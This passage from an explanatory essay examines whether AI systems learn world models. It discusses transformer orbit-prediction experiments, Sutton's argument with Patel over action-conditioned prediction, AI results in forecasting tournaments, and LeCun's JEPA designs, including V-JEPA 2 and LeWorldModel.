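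These networks learned from simple shapes, and commercial video generators have improved a great deal since. According to *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing down stairs in a way consistent with gravity and conservation of momentum. But this only describes a convincing clip, and bouncing balls are common in ordinary video. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* adds that it is unclear whether an apple falls in a clip because of a model of the scene or because of the written prompt.

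The June 2026 survey *World Models* concludes that current generators capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. That standard is demanding, since a system could, like people, have a fairly good model of falling objects without treating any law as absolute. Kang's test outside the training range is more informative, but it is difficult to apply to commercial systems because outsiders do not know what those systems were trained on.

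### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) replies that the orbit network failed because of its design, and that transformers can learn about forces with the right inductive biases.

The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Each token began training with its own random list of numbers, so the lists for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that training had only partly corrected this. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the lists with an R² of 0.86, and points on a circle came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, a network cannot compute a force that depends on distance.

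They therefore gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. With this change, small errors grew until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, because each prediction became part of the input for the next. Adding random noise to past positions during training made the predictions much more stable. With a suitable amount of noise, this version predicted orbits better than the best version that used tokens.

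Even so, the network did not represent forces precisely until Liu and colleagues cut the number of past positions it could use from 100 to 2. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + a(rₜ)Δt²,

where rₜ is the planet's position at step t and a is its acceleration, the force per unit of mass. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last one bends the path towards the sun. Suppose that a planet circles at distance 1 with speed 1, and that the network gets its position every 0.2 units of time. The straight line misses the next position by about 0.04, which is the acceleration, 1, times 0.2². At twice the distance, the acceleration is a quarter as large and so is the correction. With only two positions to go on, a network has to work out this correction, which amounts to working out the force.

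With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the past path and continue along it. Linear probes supported this account:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks with more past positions also predicted better, probably because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. This is some evidence against the argument that better prediction leads to the underlying cause. In this experiment the better predictors used Kepler's geometry, and the researchers had to give networks fewer past positions to get Newton's forces.

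This evidence is limited because Liu and colleagues did not alter the force representation to test whether predictions depend on it, and they knew in advance to look for it. They also gave every simulated sun the same mass. With varied masses, two positions would not have been enough, because they do not show how strongly the sun pulls. The network therefore learned only how force changes with distance from a sun of that mass, which is part of Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network from which researchers recovered the full law, but those researchers had built Newton's laws of motion into its design.

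### Are Kepler's ellipses a world model?

Liu and colleagues call both the Keplerian and the Newtonian versions world models, although they argue that only the Newtonian one captures the mechanism. Whether the Keplerian version's ellipses count as a world model depends on how the term is defined.

The network largely fits Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, which concerns only the state. A simple probe can read the size, shape and direction of a planet's orbit from the network, and these are real facts about the planet that the network does not output. No experiment has yet shown that the network's predictions depend on them. Together with the planet's place on the ellipse, these facts also give its next position, so in this respect the network resembles an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets' motions.

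An ellipse does not show how the planet would move if something disturbed it, as a full transition model would have to. If a rocket engine attached to the planet fired and then stopped, the planet would follow a new ellipse. A network that uses the last two positions should predict correctly as soon as both come from the new path, but one that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the two orbits until all 100 came from the new path. Liu and colleagues did not run this test, and they only speculate that radically new situations require mechanisms.

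For a single undisturbed planet, the two models give exactly the same orbits through different mechanisms, so training on such orbits could never favour Newton's model on accuracy alone. Newton's law is itself slightly wrong about the orbit of Mercury, and Einstein's theory corrects the error. It makes more sense to ask which questions a model answers correctly than whether it is the true one.

### When training recovers the hidden variables

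Accuracy alone cannot decide between such models. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, gives conditions under which a bias towards simple functions can. They measure a function's complexity by its degree. If the hidden variables z₁, z₂ and z₃ each take the value −1 or 1, then z₁z₂ + z₃ has degree 2, because its longest term multiplies two variables.

Suppose a learner must solve many tasks, each a function of the hidden variables. If every possible function is equally likely, a bias towards simplicity does not help the learner find those variables, because any other set of variables that carries the same information makes some tasks simpler and others more complex, and the differences cancel out. But if simple tasks are even slightly more common than they would be if all functions were equally likely, the true variables have an advantage. In that case, as the number of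 tasks grows without limit, the learner with the lowest total degree recovers all the hidden variables, except for their order and which value of each counts as positive.

The proof applies to an ideal learner that has already found the simplest solution, not to the training of a real network. It assumes the right kind of simplicity bias, which depends on the architecture. It also assumes that the data fully determine the hidden variables and that, in a few tasks, the correct output is simply one of those variables.

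The experiments fit these conditions loosely. Random walks through Manhattan pose more varied problems than shortest routes do. Predicting undisturbed orbits is close to a single task, and the theory gives no reason to expect a network trained on a single task to recover anything. Distance is a simple function of position, but turning coordinates into unrelated tokens also made it hard for the network to compute.

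Zhang and colleagues tested the condition on architecture with data like Kang's. They trained transformers on thrown objects and on colliding pairs, then tested them on speeds and sizes outside the training range. In one version, they replaced half of the functions that certain units apply with functions that either square a number or leave it unchanged. The height of a thrown object depends on the square of the time, so squaring suits the problem. Both versions had almost no error on the training data, but the modified one made smaller errors outside the training range. The experiments were small, and the researchers present them only as a demonstration of the idea.

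### From small networks to large ones

The taxi, orbit and Othello networks show that a network can predict almost perfectly in familiar situations without the model that a person would expect. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in the large language models of 2026, which are far larger and learn from far more varied data. The results on random walks and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues both suggest that more varied data should help a network learn the expected model.

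The taxi study included a small test of language models. The researchers gave eight of them, including GPT-4, clues about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated them alike in only 21% of cases, and the best of the eight models did so in 53%.

The orbit study also tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stronger models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt called the forces only "outcomes". Since the masses stay the same within one system, every correct answer was the same constant divided by the square of the distance. Most of the results were poor. All three models can produce Newton's law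 on request, so they seem to have failed to recognise that it applied. However, the test covered only five solar systems, and the researchers could not fine-tune these models or run the full inductive bias probe on them.

Both sets of scores come from older, much less capable models, so they do not describe the models of 2026. Success on the same task today would be hard to interpret, because large models are trained on textbooks that state Newton's law, and many can write a program to fit a formula to the numbers. A correct answer would show that a model can recognise where a known law applies, but not that predicting orbits had led it to the law.

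## Sutton's test of predicting what will happen

The orbit networks trained on undisturbed planets, so they could predict well without learning what a push would do. Richard Sutton thinks a world model has to include this kind of knowledge, so that an agent can use it to predict what will happen if it acts. He argues that language models don't have such a model. He made this argument in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, who defended language models.

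### A model that takes actions as input

Sutton described an agent with four parts. A policy chooses what to do in the present situation, and a value function gives a number for how well things are going. Perception builds the state representation, the agent's sense of where it is now. The last part is the transition model,

p(s′, r | s, a),

which gives the probability of each next state s′ and reward r when the agent takes action a in state s. Sutton calls it the agent's "physics of the world", though it also covers everyday knowledge, such as how to get from California to Edmonton. The agent learns it by doing things and seeing what happens. Reward is a small but crucial part of what it predicts.

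Dyna, which Sutton published in 1990, uses such a model to learn faster. Suppose a robot starts at one end of a row of five squares and gets a reward when it reaches a charger at the other end. On the first trip, a simple learning rule credits only the last step. Each later trip carries the credit back about one square, so it takes about four trips before the reward affects what the robot does in the first square. In Dyna, the robot also stores the result of every step in a transition model. Between real steps, it picks a square and an action it remembers, looks up the result in the model, and learns from this imagined step as if it were real. Enough imagined steps can carry the credit all the way back after a single trip. But when the model's prediction is wrong, the robot learns from that too. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns that learning from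 simulated experience depends on the model's accuracy, particularly in situations unlike those in its training data.

OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, is Sutton's more recent design for a complete agent. An option is a way of acting together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach the door. The agent picks features of its experience that seem worth bringing about and learns an option for achieving each one. It then learns a transition model of each option, which predicts where the agent will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way. These models let it plan a journey in a few large steps, such as getting to the airport and flying to Edmonton, instead of millions of muscle movements.

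Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton said that the field had no system that learns a model and then plans with it. He admitted that there was probably a counterexample, and Zhu describes several, including MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that uses a learned model to search through possible moves. Javed narrowed the claim to systems that plan with abstractions they have discovered themselves. Nearly all systems, including language models, fail that test.

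Sutton also cares where a model comes from. Patel pointed out that a language model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is more like ordinary planning, because the operations are known, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world.

### State as a set of predictions

Sutton does not object to prediction itself. In 2001, Michael Littman, Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed predictive state representations, in which an agent's state consists entirely of predictions. Each prediction concerns a test, and gives how likely the agent is to observe certain results if it takes certain actions.

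Suppose a robot is in a dark corridor three squares long. It can step left or right, and its only sensor registers a bump when it hits the wall at either end. The robot's square can be identified from two predictions, whether it would bump if it stepped left and whether it would bump if it stepped right.

| Situation | Chance of a bump on stepping left | Chance of a bump on stepping right |
|---|---|---|
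| Left square | 1 | 0 |
| Middle square | 0 | 0 |
| Right square | 0 | 1 |
| All three equally likely | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the robot starts with no idea where it is, steps left and feels no bump, it must now be in the left or the middle square, so the two numbers become 1/2 and 0. The robot can update them after every step without using the idea of a position, yet anyone who knows the numbers can work out how likely each position is. Littman, Sutton and Singh proved that an agent never needs more tests than there are hidden states in the usual description of its environment.

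These predictions cover each course of action open to the agent, whereas causal states concern only what an observer will see. Sutton objects that language models predict the wrong thing.

### What people say and what happens

Patel began with a short version of Sutskever's argument that a system would have to build a world model to emulate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton answered that imitating people is not the same as modelling the world, because it is the people who have the model. He said language models can "predict what a person would say", but not what will happen.

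Patel suggested that imitation could still give a network a good prior, meaning reasonable first guesses that later experience can correct. Sutton replied that a prior has to be about some truth. In his view, an agent that predicts the result of an action can check the prediction against what happens, but nothing in a language model's training defines the right thing to say. This argument seems to confuse what a speaker should have said with what came next in the text. A predictor can check its guesses against what came next, which is all it needs in order to learn, even though the text doesn't establish what the speaker should have said.

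People also write about what happened, so predicting their words can mean predicting events. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, made this argument two years earlier in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a network would have to anticipate how the experiment came out. To predict a news report, it might have to foresee an event that no human could have. His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Anyone can write such a line by multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but a network predicting the line reads 3,233 first and has to factor it. No known method can practically factor the product of two very large primes.

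Yudkowsky says the same of human error. People make mistakes without trying, but a system has to know a person well enough to predict which mistake they will make. He compares the system to an actress who plays someone's errors correctly without being as prone to error herself. He concludes that a predictor can need more intelligence than the people whose text it predicts.

One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw no reason to think real networks could ever predict that well. Another objected to Yudkowsky's claim that predicting internet text is harder than being a human, arguing that a brain also predicts, and that perfectly predicting what will reach the eye would be as hard as perfectly predicting text. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering people who thought training on human text could never teach a network anything humans can't do, and that he had not meant to compare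 how hard the two tasks would be to do perfectly.

His argument succeeds against those people, but it shows what the training objective rewards, not what networks learn. Training also rewards foresight less often than his examples suggest. A paper's abstract usually gives the main result before the results section does, and a headline summarizes the story below it. Developers also generally shuffle their training documents, so a network may be trained on the result of an election before it reaches an article written the week before the vote. It can then lower its loss on that article by remembering the result. Testing whether language models can predict events requires asking them about events that haven't happened yet.

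### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind, with 1,000 questions that a program generates and regularly updates. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others come from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasters respond, so the answers can't be in the training data.

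ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. Several models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', though there may still be a difference that the test could not detect.

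Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were catching up with human scores that had not been updated since 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human scores age. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that most questions resolved so far have short time horizons and come from databases. A system could do well on many of these questions by extending past trends.

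The market questions have a different weakness, because forecasters see the current market price, which already combines the judgement of many people. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared each forecaster with the price it had received. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median forecast was one of the two that came closest. So parity between the AI systems and the humans on these questions doesn't show that either knew anything the market didn't.

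Better evidence comes from the Metaculus Cup, a contest with several hundred entrants on a forecasting website. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Entrants earned more points for forecasts that were closer to the truth and stayed close for longer.

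The humans in the Cup were not necessarily the world's best, and its questions concerned events only about four months ahead. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest between 173 bots and a team of professional forecasters, with 297 scored questions about events between January and May 2026. The professionals still did better, and as of May they had won every such comparison, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

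Sutton's claim that language models can't predict what will happen is therefore hard to defend if taken literally. Systems built on them predict many public events over a few months about as well as skilled people do, although it isn't clear that they match the best forecasters.

### How much of this comes from the language model

The winning systems combined a language model with other software. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the usual design as a language model inside a scaffold, a program that guides it through a long research process. The blog's author asked one of these systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%.

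The spring 2026 Metaculus Cup gives a rough idea of how much a specialised scaffold improves a language model's forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a simple bot that combined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search service. It came 33rd, ahead of most of the 1,130 human entrants. But many people enter only a few forecasts, and among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot also ranked 33rd. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a specialised system from the start-up Preseen came third in the same contest. The two systems may have used different language models, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems.

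Other comparisons don't isolate the language model either. Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but searched in different ways, and found no difference between them beyond chance. This shows that one search service is about as good as another, but it doesn't show that a bot could do without one. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* found that the design of the scaffold matters much more once everyone uses a leading model.

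Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, attributes the systems' success mainly to speed. He thinks their judgement is generally worse than a human's, but they can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's documents. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans.

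A forecaster that succeeds by looking up more facts needs less of an internal model of the world, so these results support Sutskever's argument less than they first appear to. Still, search supplies only what people have already written, and the language model in these systems has to turn that news into a probability for an event nobody has reported yet. It is unclear how much of this skill the model learned by predicting text, because its developers also trained it further in other ways.

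### Predicting an event and predicting the effect of an act

Sutton's transition model has to predict what follows from the agent's own choices. A forecaster in the Metaculus Cup who predicts the price of oil doesn't influence it, so someone could be very good at forecasting without being able to predict the effects of their own choices.

Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. Suppose the economy has an even chance of being bad in 2026. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% of the time if it is good, because voters blame the party in power. Whoever wins, a bad economy stays bad in 2027 with probability 70%, and a good one turns bad with probability 20%. Then the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 53% if the Democrats win and about 33% if the Republicans do. A perfect forecaster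 would give these figures, but a voter would be wrong to read them as the effect of the election, because in this example the winner doesn't affect the economy.

Written records are full of such patterns. People who report taking a medicine are more often ill than people who don't, and a network that predicts text well will learn this whether or not the medicine works. To estimate the effect of a choice, the network has to compare cases that are alike in everything else that matters. In the election example, the difference disappears once we compare only cases in which the 2026 economy is the same. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI system could make many such comparisons by forecasting every combination of a dozen or so factors. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

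AI systems did significantly worse even on ordinary conditional questions, of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article. This is limited evidence, because it is a second-hand report about older models, and the institute is preparing a better test. To study causal questions, it plans to use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Unlike an election, a saved game can be reloaded, so researchers can change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it makes.

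### Is a token an action or an observation?

Sutton also argued that next-token prediction isn't prediction of the world. When Patel suggested that it was "prediction about what's next", Sutton said that the next token is what the model should say, so it is the model's own action and "not what the world will give them" in response. Patel had already pointed out that one can ask a language model how a user is likely to respond. Sutton accepted that the model would answer well, but did not count the answer as a prediction.

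Sutton's description fits a chatbot in use, since the tokens it produces are its replies. It doesn't fit pre-training, where tokens are closer to observations because the network predicts text that people have already written and its predictions don't affect what comes next. Sutton himself said a moment later that next-token prediction isn't a goal, because the tokens "come at you" and predicting them doesn't influence them.

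Many texts also record both actions and responses. In the log of a computer session, for example, someone types a command to delete the file "report", then a command to list the files, and the computer prints a list without "report" in it. A network trained on such logs has to predict the person's commands and also the computer's output. Zhu writes this as

p(a, o | h) = π(a | h) · p(o | h, a),

where h is the history so far, a the next action and o the observation that follows. (He also includes the agent's task, left out here.) The first factor on the right is a policy. The second predicts the consequences of an action, and it becomes a transition model if the history takes the place of the state. The same network learns both by predicting the next token.

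So the form of the training does not prevent a language model from learning transitions, and earlier work by Núñez-Molina and colleagues shows that small transformers can learn them in simple planning domains. It is less clear whether ordinary text contains enough of the right examples. Logs of this kind mostly record sensible commands, and the taxi networks that learned only from efficient routes performed badly on detours. Zhu also cautions that ordinary pre-training doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long sequences. Later training may not help much, because developers usually score a chatbot only on its own replies, not on how well it predicts the user's.

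Researchers have tested language models in text environments, where a program describes a situation in words and responds to typed actions. *WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as showing that the models predict well over short horizons but have limited reliability over longer ones, unless they get extra structure or training. Small errors add up quickly. If a model predicts each response correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 20 responses in a row right only 36% of the time. An agent can reduce the effect of these errors by replanning after each step, using what actually happened.

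Several groups have therefore trained language models further on records of interaction. Zhu describes web agents that use a language model to simulate how a site will respond to an action before they take it, and others in which one network both predicts and acts. This supports Patel's view that a language model can be a good starting point for learning from experience. It doesn't show that text alone was enough, since these records are much closer than text to the data Sutton recommends.

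### Being surprised and changing

Sutton's remaining objection is that language models have no prediction "in the substantive sense", because they don't change when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that they do change course within a conversation. For example, a model working on a math problem may write that its approach is wrong and try another. He also described training as updating on surprise. Sutton repeated that the models don't change in response to what happens.

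Whether Sutton is right depends on what has to change when a model receives unexpected data. During training, each surprising token leads to a change in the weights, but during use only the model's internal activity changes. That was still enough to improve predictions when Balcells and colleagues gave language models letters from unfamiliar processes, which is adjustment to unexpected data by ordinary standards. But the improvement lasts only as long as the text remains available to the model, and a new conversation starts from the same weights as before.

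In 2026 Sutton told Sequoia Capital that a language model's "weights never change" once people are using it, and he found it absurd to claim PhD-level expertise for a system that has stopped learning. Creating a language model involves forming many new concepts, and he wants that to happen more than once. Javed agreed that extra context changes a model's state and therefore its predictions, but he doesn't call this learning.

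Javed also gave two exceptions, both from the programming tool Cursor. In one, as he understands it, the company collects data from many users of its Tab model, which suggests code, and then updates the weights in one batch. He considers this a real but inefficient form of continual learning, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else. Updating a network on one person's data as it arrives tends to destroy what the network had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this problem can be solved, and his proposals include giving every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and regularly adding new units with random weights. Javed expects developers would have to train a new model from scratch with these methods.

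Li, Ran and colleagues built a system in which surprise does change the weights. A language model designs molecules, and before a program tests each one, the model has to predict how it will score on five properties. The training reward for each step is

(1 − α)s + α(1 − D),

where s is the molecule's overall score, D is the size of the prediction error, and α sets how much the prediction counts. If α is 0.2, a molecule with a score of 0.6 earns 0.58 when the error is 0.5 and 0.66 when it is 0.1. The model therefore gains by finding good molecules and also by knowing in advance how good they are.

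After 3,000 tests, the system's ten best molecules had an average score of 4.26, compared with 4.18 for the best competing method. This lead is small, since the competitor's results varied by about 0.19. The scores measure the quality of the molecules, not the accuracy of the predictions. But the experiment does meet Sutton's demand on a small scale, because the model predicts the result of its own proposal, receives the true result, and changes when its prediction was wrong. It does this only while the researchers' training program is running, and only for one narrow kind of action.

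A system can have a model without being able to revise it. A printed street map never changes, but it is still useful for planning a route. Sutton would reply with what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any agent that every model of it is a severe approximation. The agent therefore has to keep adjusting its model to the part of the world it is in. This is a good reason to want agents that keep learning and to expect a fixed model to go out of date, but it doesn't show that a language model has no model of the world when its training ends.

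## LeCun's definition of a model used for planning

Yann LeCun agrees with Sutton that a world model has to predict the results of actions. But while Sutton's agents learn from reward, LeCun wants an agent to plan with its model and use reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted. LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist. He has a commercial interest in the argument, because he is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised over $1 billion to build world models.

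Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports the definition he gave there on 1 April. A world model takes the current state of the world and "an action that you imagine taking", and predicts "the next state of the world that will result from this action or intervention". In his lecture slides, titled *World Models* like the survey cited earlier, he added that the model should predict in an abstract representation space. He also wrote that it should not be, among other things, a world simulator or a video generation system.

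LeCun's formula, which dates from 2024, has two steps:

hₜ = Enc(xₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = Pred(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ, zₜ)

The encoder, Enc, turns an observation xₜ, such as a camera image, into a representation hₜ. The predictor, Pred, then computes the next state, sₜ₊₁, from hₜ, sₜ (the previous estimate of the state), aₜ (an action), and zₜ (a variable representing unknown factors that could affect the outcome). The formula therefore contains both a state representation and a transition model.

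A language model fits the formula if the encoder passes tokens on unchanged, the state is the text so far, and there is no separate input for an action. Actions can still appear in the text, as in the computer logs described earlier. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that language models have a "limited world model" but that "they don't know how the world works".

### Moving a cup

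Suppose a robot arm detects a cup on a table, and the arm's owner gives it a photograph of the cup on a tray, 30 cm to the right and 10 cm further back.

1. The encoder turns the camera image and the photograph into two states, the present one and the goal.
2. The planner proposes many sequences of actions, at first more or less at random.
3. For each sequence, the predictor works out the state after the first action, then uses that state and the second action to predict the next one, and so on.
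4. The planner scores each sequence by the squared distance between the final predicted state and the goal.
5. It makes new proposals similar to the best ones and scores those, until the scores stop improving.
6. The robot carries out the first action or two, takes a new picture and plans again.

Suppose the state is just the cup's position in centimetres. The cup starts at (0, 0), and the goal is (30, 10).

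| Proposed actions | Predicted position | Squared distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm without gripping the cup | (0, 0) | 1,000 |
| Push the cup to the right | (24, 0) | 136 |
| Grip the cup and carry it slowly | (29, 12) | 5 |
| Grip the cup and swing it across | (30, 10) | 0 |

The last plan has the best score, but it would spill the coffee. LeCun therefore adds guardrail costs, which penalise any predicted state that breaks a safety rule. With a penalty of 1,000 for tipping the cup, the slow plan scores best. But a planner can avoid an outcome only if its state represents that outcome, and two coordinates don't record whether the cup is upright.

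The variable z represents what the robot can't see, such as whether the cup is full. Suppose the cup is equally likely to be full or empty. A quick grip has a cost of 0 if the cup is empty and 16 if it is full, while a careful grip has a cost of 9 either way. The quick grip is better on average (8), but the careful grip is better in the worst case. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) allows planning to minimize either the average or the worst-case cost.

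LeCun contrasts this with systems that go straight from a state to an action, including, in his view, agents built on language models. At Brown he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions. That seems too strong, given the web agents that simulate a site's response before they act. He was more careful in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika, where he said that a pure language model does no search, but that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to pick the best.

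### Why LeCun wants to predict abstract states

LeCun accepts much of Sutskever's premise but disagrees about what the system should predict. He told Manyika that he had worked on video prediction for years, hoping that a system trained this way would come to understand how the world works.

A network can give a probability to every possible next token in text because the vocabulary is finite. Doing the same for every possible next frame of a video is harder. A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible versions, and earlier frames don't determine most of the detail in the next one. If a network must produce a single picture and training penalises the squared error of each pixel, its best answer is the average of all the possible pictures. For example, when a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the network predicts a faint ball in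 both places.

Researchers have found ways around both problems. iGPT predicted images one pixel at a time, which gives every image a probability without listing them all. Modern video generators produce sharp clips because they generate one possible future instead of averaging several. LeCun's claim that token-based generative models "simply do not work" for such data is too strong, at least if working means producing convincing clips.

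His better argument is that a planner doesn't need most of this detail. He gives the example of the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and amount, ignoring the position and speed of each molecule. He also points to the planets, some of which appear to move backwards in our sky at times. Their motion looks complicated until we treat the Earth as another planet that goes round the Sun and sometimes overtakes others. As the earlier example showed, the two planetary schemes can give the same predictions, but one makes them much easier to work out.

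LeCun's method deliberately discards detail, unlike a lossless compressor, which has to reproduce every pixel, including random noise. The main reason to discard detail is that a network could predict some of it with effort even though nobody needs it, such as the exact folds of a moving curtain. Predicting that detail takes up capacity that the network could use for things that matter. A small cup fills few pixels, so, like the culprit's name in the detective novel, it has little effect on the average loss, even if the robot's task depends only on the cup. Noise is a weaker reason to discard detail, because a good probabilistic predictor can treat it as random and leave it to the residue.

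### How a JEPA avoids collapse

LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder converts the observations before and after an action into representations, and a predictor uses the first representation and the action to predict the second. Training reduces the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one. The encoder is usually trained too, so it can reduce this distance by leaving out whatever the predictor can't predict.

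A network trained to predict representations can reduce the distance between the predicted and actual representations to zero by giving every input the same representation. Its predictions are then perfect but useless, which researchers call collapse. A language model can't collapse in the same way because its target is the actual next token.

An encoder that keeps only one number per frame can illustrate what training needs to do. The training videos show cups moving on different tablecloths. Variance measures how much the number varies across all frames, and the error is the average squared error of the best prediction.

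| What the number records | Variance | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Random camera noise | 1 | 1 |
| The cup's position | 1 | Close to 0 |
| The tablecloth's pattern | 1 | 0 |

An encoder trained only to reduce prediction error could record nothing. Requiring the number to vary rules this out, and the prediction error still rules out noise. But recording the tablecloth works at least as well as recording the cup, because the tablecloth's pattern never changes during a video. Training therefore pushes a JEPA to discard unpredictable detail, but not irrelevant detail that is easy to predict. LeCun co-wrote a 2022 paper on how these systems tend to focus on slow features. A real representation contains many numbers, so it can include both the cup and the tablecloth, but this objective does not prioritize the cup.

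One way to prevent collapse is to use a second encoder to produce the targets. Its weights slowly follow those of the first encoder instead of being trained directly. LeCun wrote of this family of methods in his 2025 slides that "we don't completely understand why it works". Another way is to penalize representations that don't vary enough.

### V-JEPA 2

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a large system trained in two stages. In the first, it learned to predict the representations of hidden regions of a video from the visible regions. According to the June 2026 survey *World Models*, it trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It then identified the action correctly in 77.3% of clips in Something-Something v2, a test of motion understanding. On Epic-Kitchens-100, where the task is to predict what a person in a kitchen will do next, it scored 39.7% on a measure of how often the right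 answer is among five guesses.

The system did not yet take actions as input, so it was not a world model in LeCun's sense. In the second stage, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which included the arm's movements but no rewards. The result, V-JEPA 2-AC, could plan movements for robot arms in new environments without training on the specific task.

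This supports LeCun's view that a system can learn a lot from watching before it learns to act. However, people gave the robot subgoals for its manipulation tasks, so V-JEPA 2-AC didn't have to produce them. In the cup example, people might supply one picture of the arm holding the cup and another of the cup on the tray. LeCun wants a higher-level model to produce subgoals like these. In his example of a trip from his New York office to Paris, the higher level decides to go to the airport and a lower level works out how to get a taxi.

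According to French Tech Journal, the later V-JEPA 2.1 trains on the visible parts of a video as well as the hidden ones, and captures fine-grained motion and the overall scene.

### LeWorldModel

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a much smaller JEPA, which LeCun co-designed. It has 15 million weights, represents each frame with 192 numbers, and can train on a single graphics chip in a few hours. The encoder and predictor learn together from recorded images and actions, with no rewards. The training loss has two terms:

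L = ‖ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(S)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted representation ŝₜ₊₁ and the actual one, sₜ₊₁. The second, SIGReg, prevents collapse, in which every frame has the same representation. It projects a batch of representations, S, onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values in each direction depart from a bell curve. Collapsed representations would form a single spike in each direction, so the penalty would be large. The weight λ, normally 0.1, is the only setting that needs much tuning. PLDM, an earlier system that also learned everything from images, had six such settings.

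Maes and colleagues tested planning in four simulated environments. In Push-T, where an agent pushes a block into position, LeWorldModel's success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's. It was also higher than that of DINO-WM, which avoids collapse by using a fixed encoder pretrained on more than 100 million images. LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, because it used about 200 times fewer tokens per frame. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions, and both PLDM and DINO-WM did better in the simplest environment, where an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that this environment varies too little for the encoder to easily produce 192 numbers that each follow a bell curve.

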